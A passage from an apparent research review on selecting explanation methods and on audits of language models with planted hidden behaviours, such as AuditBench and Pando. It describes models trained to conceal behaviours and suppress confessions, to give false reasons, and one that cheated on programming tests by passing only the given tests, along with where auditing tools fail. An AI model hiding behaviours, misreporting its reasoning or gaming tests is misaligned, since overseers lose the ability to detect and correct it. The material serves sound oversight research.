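The results for beans and rice are very good, though the gate also withheld about 40% of the stable explanations. The pool mixed ten noise levels, so part of the gain may have come from detecting which inputs had the most noise. The gains were smaller with LIME on a neural network. On wine, average stability fell from 0.747 to 0.725 when the gate left out the most uncertain half.

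An overseer could have predicted the trouble with wine from how little the random forest's uncertainty varied across inputs. The standard deviation of uncertainty was only half its mean for wine, compared with about one and a half times its mean for beans and rice. When a model is about equally uncertain on every input, a gate based on uncertainty has little information for telling inputs apart. The ratio of standard deviation to mean can be calculated without generating any explanations, so it is worth computing before building such a gate.

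The evidence on faithfulness comes from comparing groups of 50 inputs, and the paper doesn't give a correlation. The researchers replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with their median values and measured how far the prediction moved. The prediction moved much further for inputs with low uncertainty, which they interpret as a sign that the explanations for those inputs were more faithful. But a confident prediction is far from the model's average output, so replacing almost any feature with its median may move it a long way. Comparing SHAP's top features with randomly chosen ones on the same input would have distinguished between these two possibilities, but the experiment only compared different groups of inputs.

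In another test, the researchers added up to ten meaningless features for each real one and retrained the models. Explanations for uncertain inputs gave more weight to the meaningless features. The researchers count this against the explanations, but a model trained on so much noise may use some of it, and if it does, a faithful explanation should include those features.

The correlations with stability stayed clearly negative on neural networks under three standard attacks that alter inputs to disrupt predictions, though they were slightly weaker for LIME. These attacks targeted the prediction. A harder test would use inputs designed to keep measured uncertainty low while making the explanation wrong.

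The argument for the untested routing rule also has a gap. For random forests, the study used TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values exactly and quickly, and the explanations were still unstable on uncertain inputs. More computation could not have helped, because the explanations were already exact and the forest's own behaviour changed abruptly. Routing an input to a method that uses more computation makes sense when the explainer is unreliable, as in *Selective Explanations*, but warning the overseer is more useful when the model itself is erratic.

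Applying this approach to language models would require a different uncertainty estimate, since few overseers can train an ensemble of large models. Mikriukov and colleagues show that an estimate from another model can work on tabular data, where a random forest's uncertainty also tracked the stability of explanations for other tree-based models. They warn that this may fail where the two models' decision boundaries differ. For text, overseers could measure how much a language model's sampled answers vary, but this variation also rises when a question has several good answers.

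### Choosing the type of explanation

Uncertainty can also guide the choice between different kinds of explanation. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, separated epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data itself, as when two classes overlap and similar inputs have different correct labels. Their protocol has three outcomes:

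- If epistemic uncertainty is high, it gives no ordinary explanation and tells the user that the model lacks training data there.
- If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, it gives a counterfactual, which here means the nearest training example with a different label.
- If both are low, it gives SHAP values.

The reasoning is that where classes overlap, a small change to the input can alter the prediction, so a counterfactual is close to the input, while a list of important features may be long and unstable. Where classes are well separated, feature importance should be steadier and counterfactuals far from the input.

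On ten tabular datasets, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and distance to the counterfactual ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 for the best of three uncertainty measures. That measure uses the labels of an input's nearest neighbours. If those labels are mixed, an example with a different label must be nearby, so the two quantities partly measure the same thing. With a measure from a random forest, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

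Zhu and colleagues measured SHAP's instability by drawing 30 points close to each input and finding the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. With the neighbour-based measure, higher aleatoric uncertainty correlated with less stable SHAP values on seven of the ten datasets. After they removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, this was true on nine datasets, and the correlation on the wine dataset rose from −0.31 to 0.52. Filtering on one kind of uncertainty can therefore make the other more informative, which suggests that a selector should receive both as separate features.

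These results don't show that the protocol picks the better explanation. Stability and distance are measured on different scales, and the study never scored SHAP and a counterfactual on the same input with a common measure such as counterfactual simulatability. A nearby counterfactual may be easy for a person to act on, but its closeness isn't evidence of how the model reached its output. The two types of explanation also answer different questions, and what an overseer wants to know doesn't change with the model's uncertainty.

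### Rejecting poor explanations

Machine-learning researchers have long built models that decline to make a prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to explanations. Its method, REX, first computes a SHAP explanation and scores its faithfulness and stability. A classifier then uses the attributions and the two scores to estimate whether the explanation is good. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and passes the case to a person.

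What REX learned depends on its labels, which in the main experiments counted an explanation as good only if it passed three tests. Explanations failed if they were among the least faithful 10% or the least stable 10%. The third test was for plausibility and used rules instead of human judges. For two medical datasets, the rules followed clinical guidelines about which features should matter. For the other three datasets, the rules specified features that should not matter, either for fairness or because any correlation would probably be spurious.

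Stradiotti and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a random good explanation above a random bad one. Random ranking would score 0.5. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on the five datasets, beating rules that rejected unusual inputs, unconfident predictions or unusual explanations. It had an advantage, because two of the three tests used faithfulness and stability scores that REX also received as inputs, so its inputs partly contained the answer. Plausibility may still have mattered more than faithfulness or stability. On a dataset about sleep stages, a version given only the attributions and trained only on the plausibility labels scored 0.76, compared with 0.77 for the full method.

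The fairness rules have the same flaw as human annotations, because they fail an explanation that correctly reports a model's reliance on a feature it should ignore. This does little harm when rejection sends the case to a person who investigates. But if the same classifier chose among several explanations, it would tend to pick one that hid that reliance.

In a further experiment, real people saw snapshots of football shots, a model's estimate of the chance of a goal, and arrows showing how each feature affected that estimate. They rated how far they agreed with each explanation. After the researchers removed careless raters, 149 people remained, and each of the 1,050 explanations had five raters. An explanation counted as good if its average rating was at least 3 out of 5, so these labels measure plausibility to football fans. REX scored 0.64, and its best competitor scored 0.53.

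The simpler baselines in these experiments give some reason to be cautious about using uncertainty as a signal. On the sleep dataset, a rule that trusted explanations of confident predictions scored 0.24, far below chance, so confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. In the football study, a rule that trusted explanations of shots similar to the training data scored 0.39. Distance from the training data is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, so this result conflicts with Mikriukov and colleagues' finding that explanations were better where such uncertainty was low. The two studies may conflict because they define a good explanation differently. Before setting any threshold, an overseer should check whether explanations get better or worse as uncertainty rises, using the score that matters.

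REX also saves no computation, because it needs the explanation and its scores before it can decide. Its classifier takes one number per feature, so a system for paragraphs of text would need a different input, probably produced by another language model.

### Combining explanations

An overseer can merge explanations instead of choosing one. If several attribution methods estimate the same target, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. Averaging is therefore at least as accurate, in expectation, as choosing a method at random, and it requires no training. It may still be worse than the best method if the others are poor.

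Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tried to improve on averaging by testing each attribution separately. They raise and lower a feature's value slightly, or delete the feature if it is a word, and check whether the prediction moves in the direction the attribution implies. Suppose a co-applicant's income has a small positive attribution for a loan applicant's score. The attribution fails if raising that income from $1,000 to $1,200 leaves the score unchanged.

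The method then builds a new explanation one feature at a time. It starts with the feature whose changes move the prediction most, and assigns it the largest attribution from any component method that passed the test. Each later feature also gets a large passing attribution, where possible no larger than the previous feature's. If no method gave a passing attribution for a feature, that feature gets zero.

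The researchers merged explanations from LIME, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation in experiments on eight neural networks and four kinds of data. They also included an explanation made of random numbers. The merged explanation had 63% fewer failing attributions than its components and 54% fewer than the plain mean and median. For one network that read medical notes, it averaged 0.5 failures among about 48 words, compared with 4.2 for the best single method.

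However, Mollas and colleagues evaluated the combined explanation with the same test they had used to build it, and one of their checks shows how much this helped. On credit-card data with 12 features, removing integrated gradients from the components raised the average number of failures from 1.36 to 1.53, while removing the random numbers raised it to 2.37. The random numbers contain no information about the model, but they give the method another guess at each feature's sign, and the method keeps the guesses that pass. In effect, the test determined the signs, and the component methods mainly supplied candidates. An overseer who has the resources to alter every feature could read the signs directly from the results.

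The plain mean gives a fairer comparison because it is computed without using the test. Even without the random explanation, it had fewer failures than the best single method on only three of the eight networks. On engine-sensor data it did much worse, with 7.5 failures out of 14 for one network compared with 4.1 for integrated gradients. These results give only weak support for averaging when one method is clearly better than the others.

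Weighted averages may avoid this by reducing the influence of poor methods. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a later technique that scores each component explanation on complexity, stability and faithfulness, then converts the scores into weights for merging the explanations' feature rankings. Its developers compared eight ways of setting the weights, and a simple weighted sum was among the best. In their tests on five datasets, merging made explanations more robust. This is a gain in stability, but it doesn't establish whether the merged explanations are more faithful.

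The blend in *Selective Explanations* has firmer support than any of these. The researchers fitted its weights on separate calibration data and measured error against a reference that neither of the blended estimates could match. The blend's success suggests that an overseer with two estimates of the same quantity should try a fitted average before training a selector to choose between them.

### One method per dataset or per question

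Most tools for selecting an explanation method don't choose one for each input. *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) introduced AutoXAI, which takes a dataset, a model and a description of the user's needs, and searches for the method and settings that score best. It uses techniques from automated machine learning to reduce the amount of scoring. According to *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods*, AutoXAI covers only LIME, SHAP and Protodash, a method that explains by example. Another tool, eXplego, recommends one of 13 methods for tabular data based on the user's answers to two to five questions.

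That paper's own framework removes methods that don't meet the user's requirements, ranks the rest with ten different decision rules, and combines the rankings with a points system. LIME came first in 98.5% of the sensitivity tests in the first demonstration, and TreeSHAP came first in 94.3% in the second. The recommendation was therefore robust within each use case, but the tests can't show whether LIME was the best method for every input, because the framework ranked each method as a whole.

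Tools like AutoXAI search for the single best method. Comparing a per-input selector with a poorly chosen or badly tuned fixed method would make the selector look better than it is, so an overseer would do well to run a search like AutoXAI's first.

*Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026) selects an explanation technique based on the user's question. It represents the user's uncertainty as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the output and φ is what the user doesn't understand. Only a subset of the available techniques E, written E*(ω), can resolve this uncertainty. The selection problem occurs when the user picks a technique outside E*(ω). Vlases and Morrison argue that this happens because people think of their questions in ordinary language, while most interfaces make them name a technique.

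They propose a language model that reads the question and calls a suitable technique. They sketch an example for medical images that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and four techniques, but they report no experiment and leave a comparison with simply showing users the techniques to future work. That comparison matters because a language model that picked directly did slightly worse than a fixed choice in Perifanis and colleagues' router experiment.

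The argument also assumes that users can't reliably match questions to techniques, which is plausible for patients or loan applicants but less so for professional AI auditors. Its formal part is still useful for oversight because it separates suitability for the question from faithfulness. A technique in E*(ω) suits the kind of question asked, but its explanation may be unfaithful on a particular input. Routing by question could therefore come first and narrow the portfolio to methods that estimate the same thing. A per-input selector could then compare those methods on a single target, as in *Selective Explanations*.

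Vlases and Morrison point out that two people may ask the same question about the same output for different reasons. One may want to change the result while the other wants to understand the model, so the wording alone doesn't determine E*(ω). They suggest that the system could ask a follow-up question before choosing. An overseer running automated checks can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the purpose of each check in advance.

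The table compares the proposals that make a choice for each input or question. None of their developers trained a selector on explanations of some models and tested it on explanations of others.

| Work | What the method chose between | Label or signal | Baseline beaten | Tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Cheap Shapley explainer, or a blend with a sampler | Distance from a sampled explanation | Cheap explainer everywhere; sampler alone for difficult inputs | No |
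| Mikriukov and colleagues | An explanation or none | Epistemic uncertainty, with no training on explanation scores | Explaining every input, on stability in most cases | Partly: a random forest's uncertainty stood in for that of other tree models on the same data |
| Zhu and colleagues | SHAP, a counterfactual or no explanation | Two kinds of uncertainty, with no training on explanation scores | None tested | No |
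| Stradiotti and colleagues | Prediction with explanation, or neither | Faithfulness, stability and simulated plausibility; human ratings in the football study | Rejection by confidence, novelty or predicted plausibility | No |
| Mollas and colleagues | One attribution per feature from four explanations | Whether the prediction moves in the implied direction | Each component, the mean and the median, on the same test | Eight networks, but the method has no training step |
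| Vlases and Morrison | Four techniques, by the user's question | A language model's reading of the question | No experiment | No experiment |

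## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

None of those experiments used the newer interpretability tools on a language model. The nearest evidence comes from audits in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour, then check whether an auditor using a tool discovers it. These audits show that different tools find different behaviours. They give less support to choosing a tool for each input, because one good tool can beat a perfect choice between two weaker ones, and a tool's success depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour.

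An auditor in these studies gets one tool for a whole model and uses it on many prompts, so the tool is chosen for each model rather than for each input. The auditor usually succeeds by naming the model's hidden behaviour, which is a different task from faithfully explaining why the model produced a particular output.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of tools, *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, a model with "Contextual Optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

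The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, fine-tuning models either on conversations that demonstrate it (transcripts) or on invented documents that describe the model as having it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked. Models trained on transcripts did so on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51%.

The researchers therefore added a second training stage to suppress confessions, also in two versions. One version trained the model to imitate conversations with the confessions edited out. The other used KTO, which trains a model towards good responses and away from bad ones, in this case confessions. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

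The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could chat with the audited model, and in every configuration except the default it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it listed ten candidate behaviours, and the audit succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted one. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

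| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (default) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The top three are black-box tools. In text completion, the audited model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it has to begin its answer with words the auditor chose. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool, runs them all, and gives the agent the results.

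White-box tools raised the audit success rate for some training recipes and lowered it for others. On models trained with documents and imitation, adding a white-box tool raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over five tools. On models trained with transcripts and imitation, white-box tools made almost no difference. On KTO-trained models, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points when KTO was combined with documents and by 3.8 points when it was combined with transcripts. Models trained with transcripts and KTO were the hardest to audit. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse on them than plain chat, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

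These rankings also depend on how each tool is built. Honesty steering, which is meant to make the model more honest, had the lowest success rate in the table. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version with new training examples and a rule that adjusts the steering to the model's current activations. On the document-trained models, the rebuilt version found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original and 42% to 44% for no steering. A selector trained on the original tool's scores would have learned to avoid honesty steering, and would need new scores after each rebuild.

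### How much a perfect choice could add

In AuditBench, the planted behaviour Contextual Optimism is the clearest case of complementary tools. The default agent rarely found it, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one. When the audited model had to write a user's message, it wrote as someone from Anthropic, and the agent then tested whether the model treated users from Anthropic differently.

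In other cases, tools seem complementary only when the comparison leaves out the strongest ones. One model was hostile to AI regulation, which the default agent discovered in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8 runs, because the active features concerned AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. An auditor who already had one of those three tools would gain little from adding the autoencoder.

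Sheshadri and colleagues also report that activation oracles beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours in models that combined documents with imitation. That count alone is weak evidence, because with only 16 runs per behaviour, a tool no better than the default could still beat it on about six behaviours by luck.

Two behaviours have more runs than the others, so they serve as a worked example. "Animal Welfare" models withhold information from users who might harm animals, and "Defer-To-Users" models agree with users who are wrong. Each behaviour has four models, so there are 64 runs per tool. In these runs, the agent could read the 50 conversations rated most worrying or strange by Petri, an automated auditor that holds test conversations with a model.

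| Policy | Animal Welfare | Defer-To-Users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chat only | 60 of 64 | 17 of 64 | 77 of 128 (60%) |
| Always add Petri | 37 of 64 | 41 of 64 | 78 of 128 (61%) |
| Perfect choice | 60 of 64 | 41 of 64 | 101 of 128 (79%) |

Choosing the best method for each behaviour scores 18 points higher than the better fixed policy. Chance probably explains little of this gain, since each count comes from 64 runs.

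However, the researchers singled out these two behaviours because they contrast strongly. The overall success rates imply about 318 successes with chat only and 277 with Petri. Petri is one success ahead on these two behaviours, so it must be about 42 behind on the other twelve. Adding Petri only for Defer-To-Users would raise the overall success rate from 35.5% with chat only to about 38%. Petri may also beat chat only on a few other behaviours, but using scaffolded text completion for every behaviour achieves 58.0%.

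The choice also depends on the hidden behaviour, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Chat only is better if the model is hiding a concern for animals, and Petri is better if it is hiding deference. A selector would need some outward sign that predicts the better tool before the behaviour is known. Trying chat first and adding Petri if it fails is hard because the agent always ends with ten candidates, even when none of them is right.

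Since the choice comes only once per model, an auditor could also run both configurations. If runs succeeded independently at the average rates above, one run of each would find the behaviour 85% of the time, the same as two runs with Petri. Runs with the same tool on the same model probably tend to fail together, which would favour one run of each. To show that a second tool complements the first, a study should compare adding the second tool with running the first one again.

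### Whether to believe the model's own explanation

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a choice of method that depends on whether the model explains itself truthfully, which is another fact hidden from the auditor. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts and decide whether to buy a car, using a rule based on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to state their true rule when asked for a reason, a third learned to give a false rule that cites unrelated facts, and a third were not trained to give reasons.

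An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and then predicted the model's decisions on new cases. The agent's accuracy is close to a measure of counterfactual simulatability, so it measures faithfulness more closely than a test of whether the agent can name a hidden behaviour. The table shows this accuracy in percent, with the last column and last row calculated from the published figures. Relevance patching is a gradient-based attribution method.

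| Agent's extra information | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Perfect choice for each group | 79.7 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 80.1 |

Asking a model for its reasons is the best method when those reasons are true, but it is worse than using no tool when they are false. Even an auditor who always knew whether a model's reasons were true, and chose the method accordingly, would gain only 0.8 points over always using relevance patching. This gain is less than the margin of error on each score, which is about two points.

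Acting on a guess about the model's honesty is also risky. Asking the model for its reasons scores 2.4 points higher than relevance patching if those reasons are true, and 5.6 points lower if they are false. Asking is therefore the better choice only if the auditor is more than 70% sure that the reasons are true.

The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (which produces attribution graphs) gave no reliable improvement over having no tool. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool's scores measure. Whether a fact belonged to the secret rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only about 2% in logit-lens scores, which mostly depended on which fact it was. They also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's stated reasons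 and W the tool's output. Then W can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give, measured in nats. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 points, and a tool that only repeats what the decisions and stated reasons already reveal can't raise it at all. Such a tool doesn't belong in a selector's portfolio.

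### Agents that choose when to use a tool

AuditBench also provides evidence about a different kind of selector, a language model agent that decides when to use a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool separately by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this pattern the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

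The agents often neglected useful tools, and never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often started the model's response with words it would probably have used anyway, which reveals little. Scaffolding helped because it removed these decisions from the agent and ran many varied prompts automatically.

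Noisy tools also drew agents away from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the audited model about a third as often as default agents, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made a model claim faults it didn't have, and agents followed these false leads. On models that combined documents with imitation, agents did 5 points worse with Petri than with plain chat, and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

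Agents didn't always form the right hypothesis, even from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries explicitly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

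This last problem limits what any selector could achieve. An overseer may choose the tool with the most informative output and still get a wrong answer if the reader misinterprets it. This is another reason to test a selector with the agent or person who will read the explanations.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, reproducing researchers' analyses of a model's components. An agent that could choose its own experiments made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, and did about as well as a one-shot system. The paper also reports flaws in this way of scoring, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

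Neither study tested an agent that could choose from a full set of tools, since every AuditBench agent had at most one extra tool. Haiku 4.5 is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may use tools better. For now, the results suggest that making an agent use one good tool thoroughly is safer than letting it decide.

### The same behaviour under different training recipes

*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much a tool's results depend on how researchers train a planted-behaviour model (also called a model organism). It used 61 models of about a billion parameters, each trained to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

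The study used seven training methods. Two used transcripts, two used documents, and two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Each of these three approaches was tried with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh method built the quirk into the preference data of the base model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behaviour by accident. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might succeed simply because the behaviour was stronger.

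The tools' success still varied widely. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find differed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes from one base model to another. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. The source of the training data also affected the results, even with the same quirk and method. But when the researchers retrained the cake-baking models with the same data in a different order, the scores hardly changed, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between methods.

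The biggest drop came from distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another. The researchers made 96 students by training a clean model on responses from either a planted-behaviour model from a different model family or a model prompted to show the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% in the trained models themselves. For students of DPO-trained models, the rate was 5.6%.

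The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools detect. A student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary-sounding responses, so it learns the quirk without those traces. If that is right, some of the success of activation oracles on planted behaviours comes from detecting the fine-tuning, and would disappear on a model that acquired its behaviour another way. The models were small and their quirks harmless, but the test was also easier than many real audits because the tools could compare each model with its original version.

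Another partial explanation, from Wang, Bau and Wallace's *How to train your model organism* (2026), is that planting a behaviour often damages the model. They re-examined 19 models from the lottery study and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that low scores for a tool may partly reflect damaged models.

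In their own experiment, they planted biases about a patient's race, age or gender in 163 models that answer medical questions. All three white-box tools improved audits of the race-bias models, but steering lowered the average audit score on the age-bias models by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The relationship between a model's closeness to the original and a tool's usefulness also changed with the bias. The Jacobian lens, a refined version of the logit lens, revealed more in race-bias models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in gender-bias models that had kept more of their chat quality. A selector that used closeness to the original model as a feature could therefore learn opposite rules from these two biases.

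### Training a selector on planted behaviours

A selector trained on these models may learn to recognise the training recipe rather than the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion, for example, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained with documents and imitation, and in 82.6% on those trained with documents and KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. The gap is probably because document training, like text completion, uses raw text outside the chat format. A selector could therefore do well on AuditBench by detecting document training and choosing text completion, much as selectors in black-box optimisation did well by recognising the test function. That rule would not help with a model that was never trained on invented documents about its own faults.

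In AuditBench's original KTO data, 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's response, so some models learned to invent replies from the user. The researchers found this behaviour in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost all of them from KTO-trained models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A selector trained on the faulty models could have used this accidental sign to recognise KTO training, and so to predict that white-box tools would do badly.

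There is also very little data for training such a selector. AuditBench has 56 models and 13 tool configurations, counting the default. Suppose a selector sorts models into four kinds and assigns one configuration to each. By the elementary bound from algorithm-selection theory, its average score on the 56 models could differ from its true score by as much as 35 percentage points. The gap could be even larger, because the bound requires independent draws and the 56 models share 14 behaviours and four recipes.

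Some AuditBench models may not have the behaviour they are labelled with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed the stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so far more often than the unmodified model. An audit of one of the other six could therefore fail even with a good tool. The problem may be limited to the smaller models, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour well above the normal rate.

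Nobody has trained a selector on these benchmarks, but Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an auditing tool in a similar way. They fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each model describe its own behaviour. The adapter also worked on models that researchers had trained quite differently, which is encouraging. On AuditBench as first released, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool.

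However, the adapter did much worse on new recipes than on familiar ones. In tests on Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories in training from one to seven, which raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from familiar categories. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. The choice of categories also mattered. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, adding models with harmless behaviours to the training mix cut the rate on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. When a model had none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter tended to report them anyway. A selector could fail in a similar way, by choosing tools that suit the behaviours in its training set.

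Splitting the runs at random into training and test sets would hide this problem, because the same recipes and behaviours would appear in both. A better test would hold out a whole recipe and a group of behaviours together, train the selector on the rest, and compare it with the single best tool on the held-out models. AuditBench has only four recipes, so the test should also include distilled students and models with a behaviour built into their ordinary training. A selector that passed would still need a test on behaviours nobody planted, since *Would this change your answer?* warns that a tool's measured benefit may not carry over to them.

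## Tests on natural behaviour and practice in deployed monitoring

An overseer mostly has to explain behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* tested activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders on such behaviour. None of these white-box tools helped an agent predict how the audited model would respond to an edited prompt any better than it could by reading the transcript alone. The team included developers of activation oracles and NLAs, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

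### How CHIVE finds and tests a behaviour

The study, from August 2026, uses an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). In one case, a user asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma got the function's range wrong, for instance by claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when it returns 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the names "max" and "min" had misled the model.

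CHIVE starts by sampling 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out surprising behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that can be used to check whether a single response shows it. An agent then runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. One investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models.

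The researchers take their labels only from the experiments, not from the agent's explanation. They turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out the shifts in between, which reduces mislabelling. With 30 responses on each side of the comparison, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a shift of 50 is very unlikely to be chance. The false claims are also plausible, since each comes from a hypothesis the investigating agent thought worth testing.

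For Gemma, the investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers kept 1,294 of them after balancing true and false claims and removing those with a vague cause, a result that didn't reproduce, or an edit that changed several things at once.

### No gain over the transcript

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could make up to five tool calls. An activation oracle answered one question per call about a stretch of the transcript. The NLA described the activations at up to 32 positions per call, and the sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions. The researchers excluded steering and other tools that intervene on the model, because intervening comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to forecast.

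The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result held for a second audited model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims. Changing the number of tool calls or positions changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but it found no improvement.

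Gemini's large drop with the NLA shows that results depend heavily on which model reads the evidence. Gemini chose which positions to look at, so it may have requested poor evidence or misread good evidence. Either way, a selector fitted to Opus's results could choose the wrong method for Gemini.

The NLA's text usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it almost never stated the causal link between them, which the predictor needed. A language model judge found an explicit statement of cause for only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims where the edit had no effect. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001, so the transcript already contained nearly all of their information.

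This helps explain why the same kinds of tool do better on planted behaviours. A model trained to hide a secret word often represents that word in its activations when nothing in the conversation mentions it, and an auditor can look for such oddities. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt itself, so nothing looks out of place and the auditor has to work out which of many ordinary features mattered.

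### Could a selector keep the help and drop the harm?

The tools did change Opus's answers, sometimes for the better. The published figures for Gemma imply the following shares of all 1,294 claims.

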